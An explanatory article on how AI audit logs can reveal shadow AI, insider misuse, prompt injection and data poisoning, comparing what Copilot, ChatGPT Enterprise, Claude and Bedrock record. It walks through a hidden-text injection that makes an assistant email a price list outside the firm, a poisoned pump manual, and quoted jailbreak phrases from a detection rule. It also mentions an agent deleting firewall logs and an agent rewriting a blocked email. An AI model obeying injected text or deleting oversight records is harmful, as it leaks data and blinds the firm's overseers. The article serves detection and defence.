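# Using AI audit logs to detect shadow AI, insider misuse, prompt injection and data poisoning

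## What is an AI audit log, and which four problems can it help detect?

An AI audit log is a time-ordered record of interactions with an AI system that an organisation keeps so people can search and check it later. An entry may include who used the system, when, what they asked, what the system answered, and which files and tools it used while answering. Audit logs are much older than AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary defines an audit log generally as "a chronological record of system activities", and most large organisations already keep such records of logins, payments and file access.

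Security teams hope to use AI audit logs to detect four problems. Shadow AI is staff using AI tools that nobody approved. Insider misuse is people misusing systems they are authorized to use. Prompt injection is feeding an AI system instructions that override its proper ones, often by planting them in a document or web page. Data poisoning is corrupting the data that the system depends on. The AI system's own log is a good place to look for some of these problems and a poor place to look for others, depending on where each leaves evidence.

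### An invented firm and its assistant

Tarnbrook, an invented firm with 2,000 staff, makes industrial pumps and has approved one AI assistant. The text an employee types into the assistant is a *prompt*, and the text it returns is a *response*. The assistant runs on a large language model, software that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing, and can therefore answer questions and summarise.

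The model contains nothing about Tarnbrook's suppliers or products, so the firm has connected the assistant to a *knowledge base*, a searchable collection of manuals, contracts and price lists. When a prompt arrives, the software searches this collection for matching passages and passes them to the model with the prompt, so that the model can base its answer on them.

The assistant can also open files and send email, which makes it an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools. A *tool call* is one action that an agent requests, together with its arguments (for an email, the recipient and the text) and its result. The model only produces text requesting the email. Ordinary program code reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces either another request or a final answer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls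 this code the *harness*. It matters for auditing because every tool call passes through it, and the evidence is lost if the harness doesn't record it.

A *trace* is the ordered record of one agent run, from the request through the tool calls and their results to the answer. It should contain enough information to reconstruct a sequence of events "from inception to results", the standard described in NIST's *audit trail* entry.

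### What a useful record of one exchange holds

A buyer in Tarnbrook's purchasing department asks the assistant to summarise the new terms from a supplier, Orrin Castings. The assistant finds the supplier's document in a shared folder, opens it and replies with a five-line summary. A useful record of that exchange would look something like this:

| What the record holds | Example | Metadata or content |
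|---|---|---|
| Time and run number | 14 April 2026, 09:42:07, run 58113 | Metadata |
| The person, and the account that the assistant used | The buyer's staff account; the assistant's service account | Metadata |
| Assistant, model version and settings | Assistant release 4.1, standard settings | Metadata |
| Prompt | "Summarise the new terms from Orrin Castings" | Content |
| Document: name, version, origin | Orrin terms, version 3, which the supplier emailed on 13 April | Metadata |
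| Tool calls and whether they succeeded | Open file: succeeded | Metadata |
| Arguments and returned text | The file path; the full text of the document | Content |
| Checks and approvals | Document label "commercial"; no approval required | Metadata |
| Response | The five-line summary | Content |

A *metadata record* shows only who used which service, when, and with which resources. A *content record* also includes the text of prompts, responses or tool results. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistant identify the user, the time and place of the interaction, and the files Copilot used. UiPath, which sells automation software, includes the full input and output in each log entry if the customer turns on prompt saving, and warns that the entries may then contain personal or health information. Many firms hesitate to keep content records because a complete log of what people asked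 an assistant is itself a sensitive database.

Leaving the content out also makes a log less useful. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an agent that queries a database while the log notes the call but omits the query and the returned data. An auditor can tell that the agent made the call, but not what it asked for or received. Missing fields can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose Tarnbrook forbids the assistant to email supplier prices outside the firm without a manager's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from it whether a given email broke the rule, even if the log has captured every email. Nian and colleagues class such a rule as undecidable from the record, a separate verdict from "complied" and "violated". A firm therefore has to work out which rules it will want to check before it decides which fields to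 keep.

The model version in the table can matter months after a conversation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later call unsuitable. Months afterwards, the bank's reviewers need to establish which model version was running that day, under which settings and with whose approval. The paper notes that in many organisations those facts are scattered across configuration files, software release logs and email threads.

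### Shadow AI, and the logs that surround the assistant

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools or features for work without the organisation's approval. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* describes it as use "outside of an official policy or approved approach". At Tarnbrook, an example would be an engineer pasting a customer's specifications into a free chatbot through a personal account.

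The assistant's log will not record this, because the assistant was not involved. The chatbot's provider may well have a record, but Tarnbrook cannot access it. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, an opinion piece by an employee of the company Resilience, makes the same point about customer lists that staff paste into free chatbots, saying that the firm has no audit trail and often nobody knows it happened.

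Shadow AI use is probably widespread. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026) reports a Lenovo survey of 6,000 full-time employees at large organisations, in which between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside the IT department's influence and governance. That would be roughly 400 to 670 people at Tarnbrook. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* cites Microsoft research that found a much higher share, with 71% of UK employees having used AI tools that their employer had not approved. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 71% includes people who tried a chatbot only once. On either figure, a security team that reads only the assistant's log would miss hundreds of people.

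To find them, Tarnbrook has to search logs from its other systems. Network logs list the internet services that each laptop contacted. Identity logs list sign-ins, including occasions when someone used a work account to register with an outside service. Data-source logs list who opened, changed or copied which file. Two kinds of security software make these records usable:

- SIEM, short for security information and event management, is software that collects logs from many systems, searches them and raises alerts. With a SIEM, an analyst can put a file download at 14:02 next to the same person's visit to a chatbot at 14:03.
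- DLP, short for data loss prevention, is software that spots or blocks sensitive data leaving the organisation, for instance when someone pastes text from a confidential document into a web page.

Even these miss some activity. If the engineer photographs the specifications with a personal phone and uploads the picture over a mobile network, neither the firm's network log nor its DLP software will record the upload. Activity that a given log or detector cannot show is usually called a *blind spot*. Blocking AI tools does not remove this one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, acknowledges that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". It advises them to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, and to ask staff why they want the tools. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC's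 guidance that understanding those needs helps staff get the benefits securely.

### Insider misuse

Insider misuse is harmful or forbidden use of a system by someone with legitimate access, whether deliberate or careless. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a similarly broad definition that covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts. CISA added material on AI when it revised its guide for employers in September 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). A deliberate case at Tarnbrook would be a sales manager who, a week before resigning, has the assistant gather the terms of every customer contract. A careless one would be a personnel officer who asks it to tidy up a colleague's medical notes and saves the result in a folder that the whole firm can read.

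The assistant's own log is useful here because the misuse goes through the assistant. Metadata may be enough to raise suspicion about the sales manager, who opened 300 contracts in an afternoon but normally opens three. The personnel officer's numbers look ordinary, and only the content of the exchange or a label on the file would reveal that the text was medical. Neither record proves intent. The sales manager may have been preparing a legitimate handover, which a line manager could confirm or rule out.

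Agents can make it harder to tell from a log who was responsible for an action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider has no permission to do so. In another scenario, an attacker gains control of a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because every action appears under a trusted agent's identity. The table above therefore has a place for both the person and the assistant's account, since a log with only the account would show the action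 but not who prompted it.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

A language model receives its instructions and data in a single stream of text, with no separate channel to distinguish them. In a classification of attacks on AI, NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this design, because an attacker can put instructions where the application expects data.

In *direct prompt injection*, the user is the attacker and types the overriding instruction into the prompt. For example, a Tarnbrook employee might tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal the confidential text that its developers placed before every conversation. When staff do this, it is also insider misuse, and the evidence is in the prompt. In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party hides the instruction in content that the AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. The user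 is usually innocent and often the victim.

Orrin's document could carry such an attack in a line of white type on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads the file to send Tarnbrook's price list to an outside address. The buyer would ask for a summary and get one, but the record of the run would also contain two tool calls that the prompt doesn't explain, one opening the price list and one sending an email. A metadata record would be enough to notice that mismatch. Finding the hidden line takes a content record, or at least a preserved copy of the document as it was that morning. Even then, the line and the email together would be strong circumstantial evidence, but not proof, that the line caused the email. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* rates current traces as poor support for that kind of attribution.

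Some prompt injections cause no unusual tool calls. NIST lists attacks that make a system summarise a source wrongly or leave certain sources out. If the hidden line had told the assistant to omit a price increase from the summary, the list of actions would look the same as in a run without the injection.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from, retrieves or remembers, so that its behaviour changes. For example, someone at Tarnbrook might edit a manual in the knowledge base so that it gives a pump's maximum pressure as 25 bar instead of 16. Six weeks later, a service engineer asks the assistant for the limit and gets the wrong figure, with a correct reference to the manual. The assistant has worked as designed, so its log entry looks normal. The evidence of tampering is in the log of file changes, which recorded the edit six weeks earlier.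 Once the edit is discovered, investigators can use the assistant's log to identify everyone else who received an answer based on that manual.

Searching for bulk changes may not help, because NIST cites research in which a single crafted document in a knowledge base was enough to serve several attack goals. NIST classifies this technique as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls something the model reads while in use. When the planted material is false information, however, it is more practical for people working from logs to treat it as data poisoning, because they have to start with the history of the documents.

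Poisoning can also happen long before a firm buys anything. Publishers of training data sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, and an attacker can buy some of those domains and replace their content. Tarnbrook's logs will not contain that event, but the firm can keep the kind of trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, covering a model's whole life. It would record where each dataset came from, which version went into which training run, who approved it, and every later change to the documents that the assistant searches. If a supplier announces that a dataset was corrupt, the firm can use this trail to check whether it is affected.

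Poisoning usually happens before a system is in use, but some systems keep learning from what people send them, so an attack can arrive as ordinary traffic. NIST describes a case in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. An assistant that stores notes from past conversations is open to a similar attack on a smaller scale, and its interaction log may well contain the poisoning itself.

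### Detecting a problem is different from preventing it

An AI audit log does not stop anything. If the hidden line in Orrin's document triggers an email at 09:42 and an alert reaches the security team at 09:45, the price list has already been sent. The alert may still be in time for the team to stop a second email, warn the buyer and remove the document before anyone else opens it. NIST likewise says that monitoring for direct injection may let an operator identify attempted and successful attacks, act against the users responsible and repair the weakness.

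Prevention relies on other measures. DLP software can block a message, and a firm can require a manager's approval before the assistant sends anything outside, or it can give the assistant no email tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, advising organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

One checkpoint can do both jobs, though. It can inspect each tool call before it runs, and refuse and record the call in the same step. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds from one such system. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A log of completed actions would show only the approved email. If the log also includes the blocked attempt, an auditor can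 compare the two versions and judge whether the agent corrected the message or got around the rule.

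## What do today's AI services record, and what do they leave out?

The AI service Tarnbrook had bought would determine how much of the Orrin Castings incident it could reconstruct. Microsoft stores the text of Copilot conversations separately from the audit log. OpenAI's log platform discards entries after 30 days. Amazon Bedrock records no prompts until the customer turns on logging.

The table below compares five services, based mainly on the vendors' own documentation: Microsoft's *Search the audit log*, Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, OpenAI's help pages, and AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is the AWS service through which firms run models from several developers. The Claude API, an interface through which other programs send requests to Claude, has its own row because it leaves Anthropic's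 customer a much less complete record than employees' chats in Claude Enterprise do.

| Service | Text or metadata | Delay before a record is searchable | Retention | On by default? | Main documented omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Metadata in the audit log; text in a separate store | Typically 60 to 90 minutes for core services such as Exchange; no figure for Copilot | 180 days | Yes, for most organisations | Prompt and response text, device identity, Teams use when transcripts are off |
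| ChatGPT Enterprise | Both | Minutes | 30 days | Comes with the plan, but the customer has to collect the logs | Anything older than 30 days, deleted data |
| Claude Enterprise | Metadata in the Activity Feed; text through separate requests | 1 minute | 6 years for activity; chat text follows the customer's own policy | No | Thinking blocks, text of deleted chats, Claude Code run through other clouds |
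| Claude API with an API key | Metadata only | 1 minute | 6 years | No | All prompts and responses |
| Amazon Bedrock | Both | No figure in AWS's guide | In the customer's own storage, until the customer deletes the logging configuration | No | Calls through endpoints other than the main one |

These delays matter for interrupting an attack. If the hidden line in Orrin's document triggered an email at 09:42, Claude's activity record would be searchable by 09:43. If Copilot's records take as long as those for Exchange and Teams, the Copilot record would appear between 10:42 and 11:12, but Microsoft does not commit to a time for any service.

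### One Copilot record, field by field

Suppose Tarnbrook's assistant is Microsoft 365 Copilot and the buyer types the question into its chat window. Administrators can read the resulting record in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software. The fields below come from Microsoft's documentation, and the values in the right-hand column are invented for the buyer's question.

| Field | What it holds | The buyer's record |
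|---|---|---|
| AppIdentity | The Copilot or other AI application that the person used | Copilot.MicrosoftCopilot.BizChat, the code for the chat window |
| AgentId | The custom agent that took part, if any | Empty, because the buyer used standard Copilot |
| AccessedResources | Each file, email or site that Copilot opened, what it did there, and whether it succeeded | Orrin terms: read, succeeded. Price list: read, succeeded |
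| SensitivityLabelId (one for each resource) | A code for the confidentiality label on the file | The code for Tarnbrook's "commercial" label |
| XPIADetected (one for each resource) | Whether Microsoft's software detected an injected instruction in the resource | True for the Orrin terms, if the detector caught the hidden line |
| JailbreakDetected (one for each message) | Whether the software detected a prompt meant to get round the system's rules | False |

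AccessedResources is the most useful field for an investigator. Its entries show whether Copilot read, created or changed a resource, and can include the name of any policy that blocked or restricted access. In the buyer's record, the price list is the unusual entry.

SensitivityLabelId holds a long code, so an analyst needs the firm's list of labels to translate it. The field can be empty even when the material is sensitive. Microsoft notes that a label on a SharePoint site or a Teams team does not pass to the files inside it, and that Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. Sensitive files without their own label would presumably appear in the log without one, so a rule that checks only for labelled files would miss them.

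The two injection flags are recorded in different places because an indirect injection arrives in a resource, while a direct one arrives in the user's own message. Microsoft calls the indirect kind a cross prompt injection attack (XPIA). When XPIADetected is true, an analyst can therefore tell which file to preserve but not which passage in it raised the flag. The detector can also miss attacks or flag harmless content.

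Other fields can narrow down an investigation. One gives the model's name, version and publisher. Another lists the plugins that Copilot used, and the value BingWebSearch in that field means that Copilot consulted the public web. If an injected instruction could have come from a web page, an analyst can start with the records that contain that value.

These records are harder to search than to read. The keyword box in Purview searches only the fields that all audit records share, so a search for "Orrin" may find nothing even though the file name is in the record. Microsoft tells administrators who want to filter on AppIdentity or AccessedResources to export the results to a spreadsheet file and filter them there. The most expensive tier allows exports of up to 500,000 rows.

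### The record types

Each entry also has a record type, which indicates how closely the firm controls the application. Three types cover most use:

- CopilotInteraction is for Copilot applications that Microsoft built, such as Copilot in Word or Excel. The buyer's question would have this type.
- ConnectedAIAppInteraction is for a custom-built or third-party AI application that the firm has deployed and registered. A pump-selection chatbot that Tarnbrook bought from a small supplier and connected to its staff accounts would appear here.
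- AIAppInteraction is for third-party applications that the firm has not deployed. The engineer who pastes a customer's specifications into a free chatbot could appear here, because Microsoft creates these records through its DLP software in the browser or on the network.

Microsoft's training material lists two more record types. TeamCopilotInteraction covers the AI features that take notes or moderate meetings in Teams, and CopilotResponseExported records when someone exports or copies what Copilot wrote. An investigator looking into the sales manager who collected contract terms would want the second type because it shows material leaving the application.

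Firms pay extra for AIAppInteraction records and some ConnectedAIAppInteraction records, through pay-as-you-go billing that charges for each audit record. Until a firm turns that billing on, it gets no audit records of staff using outside chatbots, and it could easily mistake the lack of records for a lack of shadow AI.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which of its products need the extra billing. The main page on Copilot audit records includes Security Copilot, Copilot in Fabric and custom applications from Copilot Studio in the standard service, but Microsoft's guide to setting up auditing puts the same three under pay-as-you-go. Similarly, one page lists audit records for changes that administrators make to Copilot's settings, while another states that auditing does not yet support those changes. A firm can settle such questions by performing the action on a test account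 and checking whether a record arrives.

### Fetching the text of a Copilot conversation

The buyer's record does not include anything the buyer typed. Microsoft's overview of Copilot compliance says the audit log captures prompts and responses, but its list of limitations says auditing does not capture their text. The published example of the Messages field supports the list of limitations, since it contains only two message numbers and a marker showing which message is the prompt.

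Without the text of the prompt, an analyst can't rule out that the buyer asked Copilot to compare Orrin's terms with Tarnbrook's own prices. In that case, opening both files, including the price list, would have been correct.

Microsoft stores the text of Copilot prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, and there are three ways to retrieve it. eDiscovery, Purview's tool for collecting legal evidence, searches mailboxes and can filter for Copilot activity. The activity explorer screen shows prompts and responses only to members of a special viewer group, which gives staff some privacy. An API returns a user's Copilot interactions to a program and is the best of the three for continuous monitoring.

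Administrators could previously use a script to read the stored copies directly from a hidden mailbox folder. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (2026) describes one such script that had worked since 2024 but began returning an "access denied" error in May 2026. The article reports finding no workaround and describes rewriting the script to use the API for interactions.

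The replacement API covers users with a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence but misses conversations with the free version. The old folder held both, and eDiscovery still finds both. Microsoft says the API also never returns interactions from personal accounts, or from AI features that do not save to Microsoft's history service. If only Tarnbrook's managers have paid licences, automated scanning of prompts would skip everyone else.

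The API's output also takes some work to read. The body of a response often contains only a pointer to the text, which is in an attachment to the record. In the article's sample, one person's month of use produced 1,071 interactions, of which 346 were prompts the person wrote and 128 were automatic, such as Word document summaries. A detection rule that counted every interaction as a prompt the person wrote would overstate their activity about threefold.

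Some conversations have no text to retrieve. If a Teams meeting has transcripts turned off, neither auditing nor eDiscovery works for Copilot's part in it. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft excludes some channels from logging, and the audit record holds only the transcript's ID number. A firm can also set the retention period for Copilot text to zero days, perhaps for privacy reasons, which leaves only the metadata record.

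An investigator may also need the document as it stood when Copilot read it. Microsoft offers a retention label that preserves the version of a file at the time it is referenced. In Copilot's chat window, this works only for files the user refers to, not for files Copilot finds and returns. Tarnbrook could preserve version 3 of the Orrin terms automatically if the buyer pointed Copilot to the file, but would have to rely on the shared folder's ordinary version history if Copilot found it by itself.

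### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI gives its business customers both text and metadata in one place. A December 2025 update to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) introduced the Compliance Logs Platform, which delivers log files, each covering a fixed period, within minutes of the events. The update added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins, and the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

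These logs are append-only, meaning OpenAI adds new entries without altering old ones. A second interface returns the state of the workspace at the moment of the request. If an employee changes a custom chatbot's instructions on Tuesday, a request on Wednesday would return only the new ones, so an investigator who wants Monday's instructions needs a log entry or an earlier copy. OpenAI recommends using the logs together with the state interface, which fills in details that a log entry refers to.

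The platform keeps data for 30 days, and OpenAI tells customers who want to keep it longer to download all logs continuously. In the poisoned pump manual case, the wrong figure surfaced six weeks after the edit, so the first 12 days of conversations about the pump would already have expired.

Firms also have to maintain their download jobs. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs and scheduled the old route for removal on 5 June. A firm that forgot to move its job to the new system would have stopped collecting conversations on that date, and each day's uncollected conversations would have expired a month later.

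OpenAI has a different log for programs that use its models through its API. It describes this log as a record of administrative activity, such as the creation of API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves.

### Claude Enterprise and the Claude API

Anthropic records events separately from the text of chats. The Activity Feed lists events such as sign-ins, new chats, file uploads and settings changes. The sample entry in Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* shows that a user created a chat at 08:09:10 on 10 April 2026, and includes the user's ID, email address, IP address and browser, along with the chat's ID. To read the chat, a program has to send the chat's ID to a different part of the Compliance API, using a key with permission to see user data.

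An event becomes searchable within a minute, and Anthropic keeps it for six years. Recording begins only when the customer enables the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the primary owner of an Enterprise organisation has to turn it on. Anthropic does not fill in earlier activity, so if Tarnbrook enabled the API on the morning after the Orrin incident, the feed would contain nothing about the incident. Anthropic keeps chat text indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit or the user deletes the chat.

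Four exclusions matter most for detection:

- **Prompts sent with an API key.** When a program calls Claude with a key, the feed holds administrative and resource events but no prompts or responses. If Tarnbrook built its own purchasing agent this way, the harness would have to save the text, or nobody at the firm would have it.
- **Use through other companies' clouds.** Anthropic does not capture sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also omits Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's own cloud or that sign in with an API key.
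- **Thinking blocks.** These hold the reasoning text that the model produces before its answer. Transcripts contain the prompts, answers, tool calls and results, so an investigator can see that an agent sent an email but cannot read the reasoning that came before.
- **Chats that users delete.** The chat stays in the list with its time of deletion, but its text is gone. A sales manager who deletes an incriminating conversation leaves evidence of the deletion and little else.

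Transcripts of agent sessions have other gaps that make prompt injection harder to detect. They omit the definitions of the tools the model could use, so they would not show an instruction hidden in a tool's description. By default, the API also cuts each tool result at 10,000 bytes, or about 1,600 words of English. If Orrin's hidden line were on the thirtieth page of a long contract, the default transcript would cut the contract off well before it. A program can request about a hundred times as much of each result, and investigators should do so.

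The feed is easy to misread in places. A "viewed" event means that a Claude app loaded a chat or file, sometimes in the background, and each load creates another event. A rule that flags anyone who views 300 files in an afternoon could therefore flag someone whose app was refreshing itself. Some actions by Anthropic's processes appear under the name of the user they affect. The feed does not record when the customer's retention policy deletes a chat.

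Since 24 September 2026 the feed has also left out file names, even for events from before that date. A program can look up a name from the file's identifier, but only while the file exists. It makes sense to do this as events come in, because an uploaded file called "customer contracts, all regions" may be the first sign of the sales manager's plan.

Owners can also export an audit log by hand from Claude's settings. According to Anthropic, that export covers the past 180 days and includes identifiers but not titles or text, so it is less useful for an investigation than the API.

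### Amazon Bedrock

According to Amazon's documentation, model invocation logging "is disabled by default". A firm has to turn it on and name a destination in its own account, which can be CloudWatch Logs (Amazon's log-search service), S3 (its file storage), or both. The log can then hold the full request and response, along with the time, the model, and the identity that made the call. The firm also chooses which kinds of data to log from among text, images, video and embeddings (lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts).

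Logging is set separately for each account and Region, Amazon's term for a geographic group of data centres, so a firm that runs models in both Ireland and Frankfurt would need to check the setting in each. The log covers only calls through an endpoint, or network address, called bedrock-runtime. It does not currently capture calls through a second endpoint, bedrock-mantle, which accepts some of the same requests. A developer could therefore accidentally stop a program's calls from being logged by changing one line of its configuration.

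Request or response bodies larger than 100 KB go to S3 as separate files. Long documents easily exceed that size and are a natural place to hide an instruction. A firm that sends its logs only to CloudWatch should add an S3 location for these larger bodies, since CloudWatch does not accept them.

The log identifies the account or role that made the call, which often belongs to a program. If 40 people at Tarnbrook use one pricing tool, every call may appear under the tool's single role. Amazon lets the calling program attach its own tags to each request, so the tool could include the employee's staff number. Amazon fills in every other field in the record itself, but the accuracy of the tags depends on the program.

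When engineers use Claude Code through Bedrock, this log can provide the record Anthropic does not keep, if someone turned it on beforehand.

### Making records searchable and complete

A firm has to get AI records into its SIEM before it can match them with its other logs. For Copilot, Microsoft offers a connector that copies the audit records into its own SIEM, Sentinel, in a table called CopilotActivity. The customer pays by the volume of data.

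Matching records depends on a stable identifier for each person. Email addresses are convenient but change when people marry or move to another part of the company. Anthropic therefore recommends its user identifier, which stays the same, as the main key. Microsoft's table has an equivalent column alongside the email address. The vendors' identifiers differ, so Tarnbrook would need a lookup table linking them to staff. Network addresses can then connect an AI record with records from laptops and the office network. This matters more for Copilot, whose audit details do not identify the device.

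Time zone differences are a common cause of failed matches between logs. Microsoft's audit search uses Coordinated Universal Time, as do the sample records from Anthropic and Amazon, so 09:42 in a British office in April appears as 08:42 in those logs. If a SIEM compared them with local times from a door-entry system without converting them, the buyer could appear to have used the assistant before arriving at work.

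Collecting the records without gaps takes care, because events can become searchable late. Suppose Tarnbrook's program requests the previous hour's activity from Anthropic every hour. An event takes place at 09:59 but only becomes searchable at 10:05. The program collects the 09:00 to 10:00 window at 10:02, and its next request covers activity from 10:00 onwards, so both requests miss the event.

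Anthropic's remedy is to overlap the windows by a few minutes. The second request would start at 09:55 and pick up the late event, along with the events from those five minutes that the program already has. The program then removes the duplicates by comparing each event's unique identifier. Duplicates can also arise without any overlap when a program retries after a network failure. Anthropic promises to deliver each event at least once and leaves it to the customer to count it only once.

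Comparing identifiers does not remove all double counting, because Copilot Studio can log several events for a single action, each with its own identifier. Microsoft warns that totals built from audit data may not match its official usage reports. A firm should therefore base a threshold such as "more than 50 prompts in an hour" on its own records, and count only entries marked as prompts.

Records also expire, so a firm that uses all of these services has to export them well within the shortest retention period, which is OpenAI's 30 days. Copilot records last 180 days by default, and firms with Microsoft's top-tier licences can extend that to a year. Claude's last six years, but chat text can disappear as soon as a user deletes it, so a firm that needs the text has to copy it as it arrives. DLP software that deletes sensitive chats through Anthropic's Compliance API should save a copy first,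 because that deletion is immediate and permanent.

A copy of the log is only useful as evidence if the firm can show that it is complete. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide a total to check against, so Anthropic recommends writing down where each export started and ended, how many records it contained and when it ran. It also advises storing a hash of each record, a short code computed from the record's contents that changes if anyone edits them. Even a complete export will omit anything the vendor didn't log.

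### What EU law requires

Some AI systems in the European Union must keep logs by law. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. If Tarnbrook's personnel department used AI to rank job applications in the EU, that system would normally be high-risk, while an assistant that summarises supplier terms normally would not.

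Three articles deal with logs. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. It does not list prompts or responses among the things to record. Its only detailed list is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

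Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (Tarnbrook in this example). Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

Six months is 181 to 184 days, depending on the starting date, so Copilot's default retention of 180 days would fall one to four days short if a high-risk system depended on it. OpenAI's 30 days would fall about five months short. In both cases the firm would need its own copy or a longer retention setting.

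The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Tarnbrook's lawyers would need to take the start date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because the 2024 version and the Commission's proposal give different dates for a recruitment system in use today.

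## How does a log search become an alert, and how many alerts are false?

A search becomes an alert when a SIEM runs it on a schedule and shows the results to an analyst. A typical rule, *Detection: M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts* from the SIEM vendor Splunk, looks for people trying to bypass Copilot's safety restrictions. Every hour, it searches a 60-minute window that ended ten minutes earlier, presumably to give late records time to arrive. It picks out prompts that contain certain phrases, scores each one from 1 to 4 and keeps those that score at least 2.

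A log search can find records that deserve attention by matching phrases chosen in advance, looking for departures from normal activity, or passing the text to a model that judges it. The choice of method depends partly on what the log contains.

### Fixed rules

The Splunk rule looks for six phrases: "act as", "bypass", "ignore", "override", "pretend you are" and "rules=". A prompt that contains "bypass" scores 3, which is enough for the search to return it. Tarnbrook's engineers would often trigger the rule by asking about bypass valves on pumps. Splunk expects false positives from security staff testing a system and from people discussing the limits of AI. It labels the rule experimental and disables it by default.

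Fixed rules take little compute, and an analyst can see at once why a record matched. A rule that searches prompts needs their text, which Copilot's audit log leaves out, so someone has to export the prompts from eDiscovery and load them into the SIEM. Running the rule every hour achieves little if the exports happen once a week. A rule that flags an assistant for opening the price list and then emailing an address outside the firm needs only the order of the tool calls, the file name and the recipient.

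A rule finds only what its author thought of, so an attacker who types "disregard" instead of "ignore" matches none of the six phrases. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson explains that in software that looks for intruders in computer systems, a more general pattern catches more variations of an attack but also raises more false alarms.

### Departures from a baseline

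A baseline describes normal activity, and the search flags activity that differs from it by more than a set amount. Suppose Tarnbrook's assistant sends about 40 emails a day to outside addresses, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 6. A common threshold is three standard deviations above the average, which would be 58 emails. The email that Orrin's hidden line triggered would bring the day's count to 41, so this search would miss it. A baseline of recipients would work better because it would flag even a single email to an address the assistant has never written to.

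This method needs weeks or months of metadata in which each person or account keeps the same identifier. It can also use text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting each prompt into an embedding and measuring its distance from earlier harmless prompts. A firm would have to keep those prompts, or at least their embeddings.

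Baselines can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but a lot of unusual activity is harmless, such as a new address that belongs to a new supplier. Axelsson notes that an attacker can train a system that relies on baselines to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary, for instance by starting small and increasing slowly.

### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give each text a score, often between 0 and 1. The firm picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. A general-purpose language model can do a similar job if the firm gives it the text and a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. Both methods need a content record, and the question about the agent needs a full trace.

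*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind that Uber runs on more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Software on staff laptops collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls with their arguments and results, and the list of tools available to it. A model can use these records to detect, for example, that a user asked for a summary of a support ticket and the agent then read login keys and contacted an outside address.

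A cheap model screens every session first and sends the doubtful ones to a stronger model, which examines them and can look up a tool's source code, known attack techniques and company policy. On the developers' own test tasks, each task cost 2.4 cents and took 18.5 seconds on average. At that price, checking 100,000 interactions a day would cost $2,400 a day, but most exchanges at Tarnbrook would be much shorter than the test tasks, which averaged 28.5 tool calls each.

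### What an analyst does with a flag

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Copilot and Azure AI incidents. The investigator first establishes the scope, which is who used which AI service and when. The investigator then looks at the context, which is what the system opened, what data it may have exposed, and whether that fits the person's normal work. The investigator weighs detection signals, such as a warning of prompt injection, only after these two steps.

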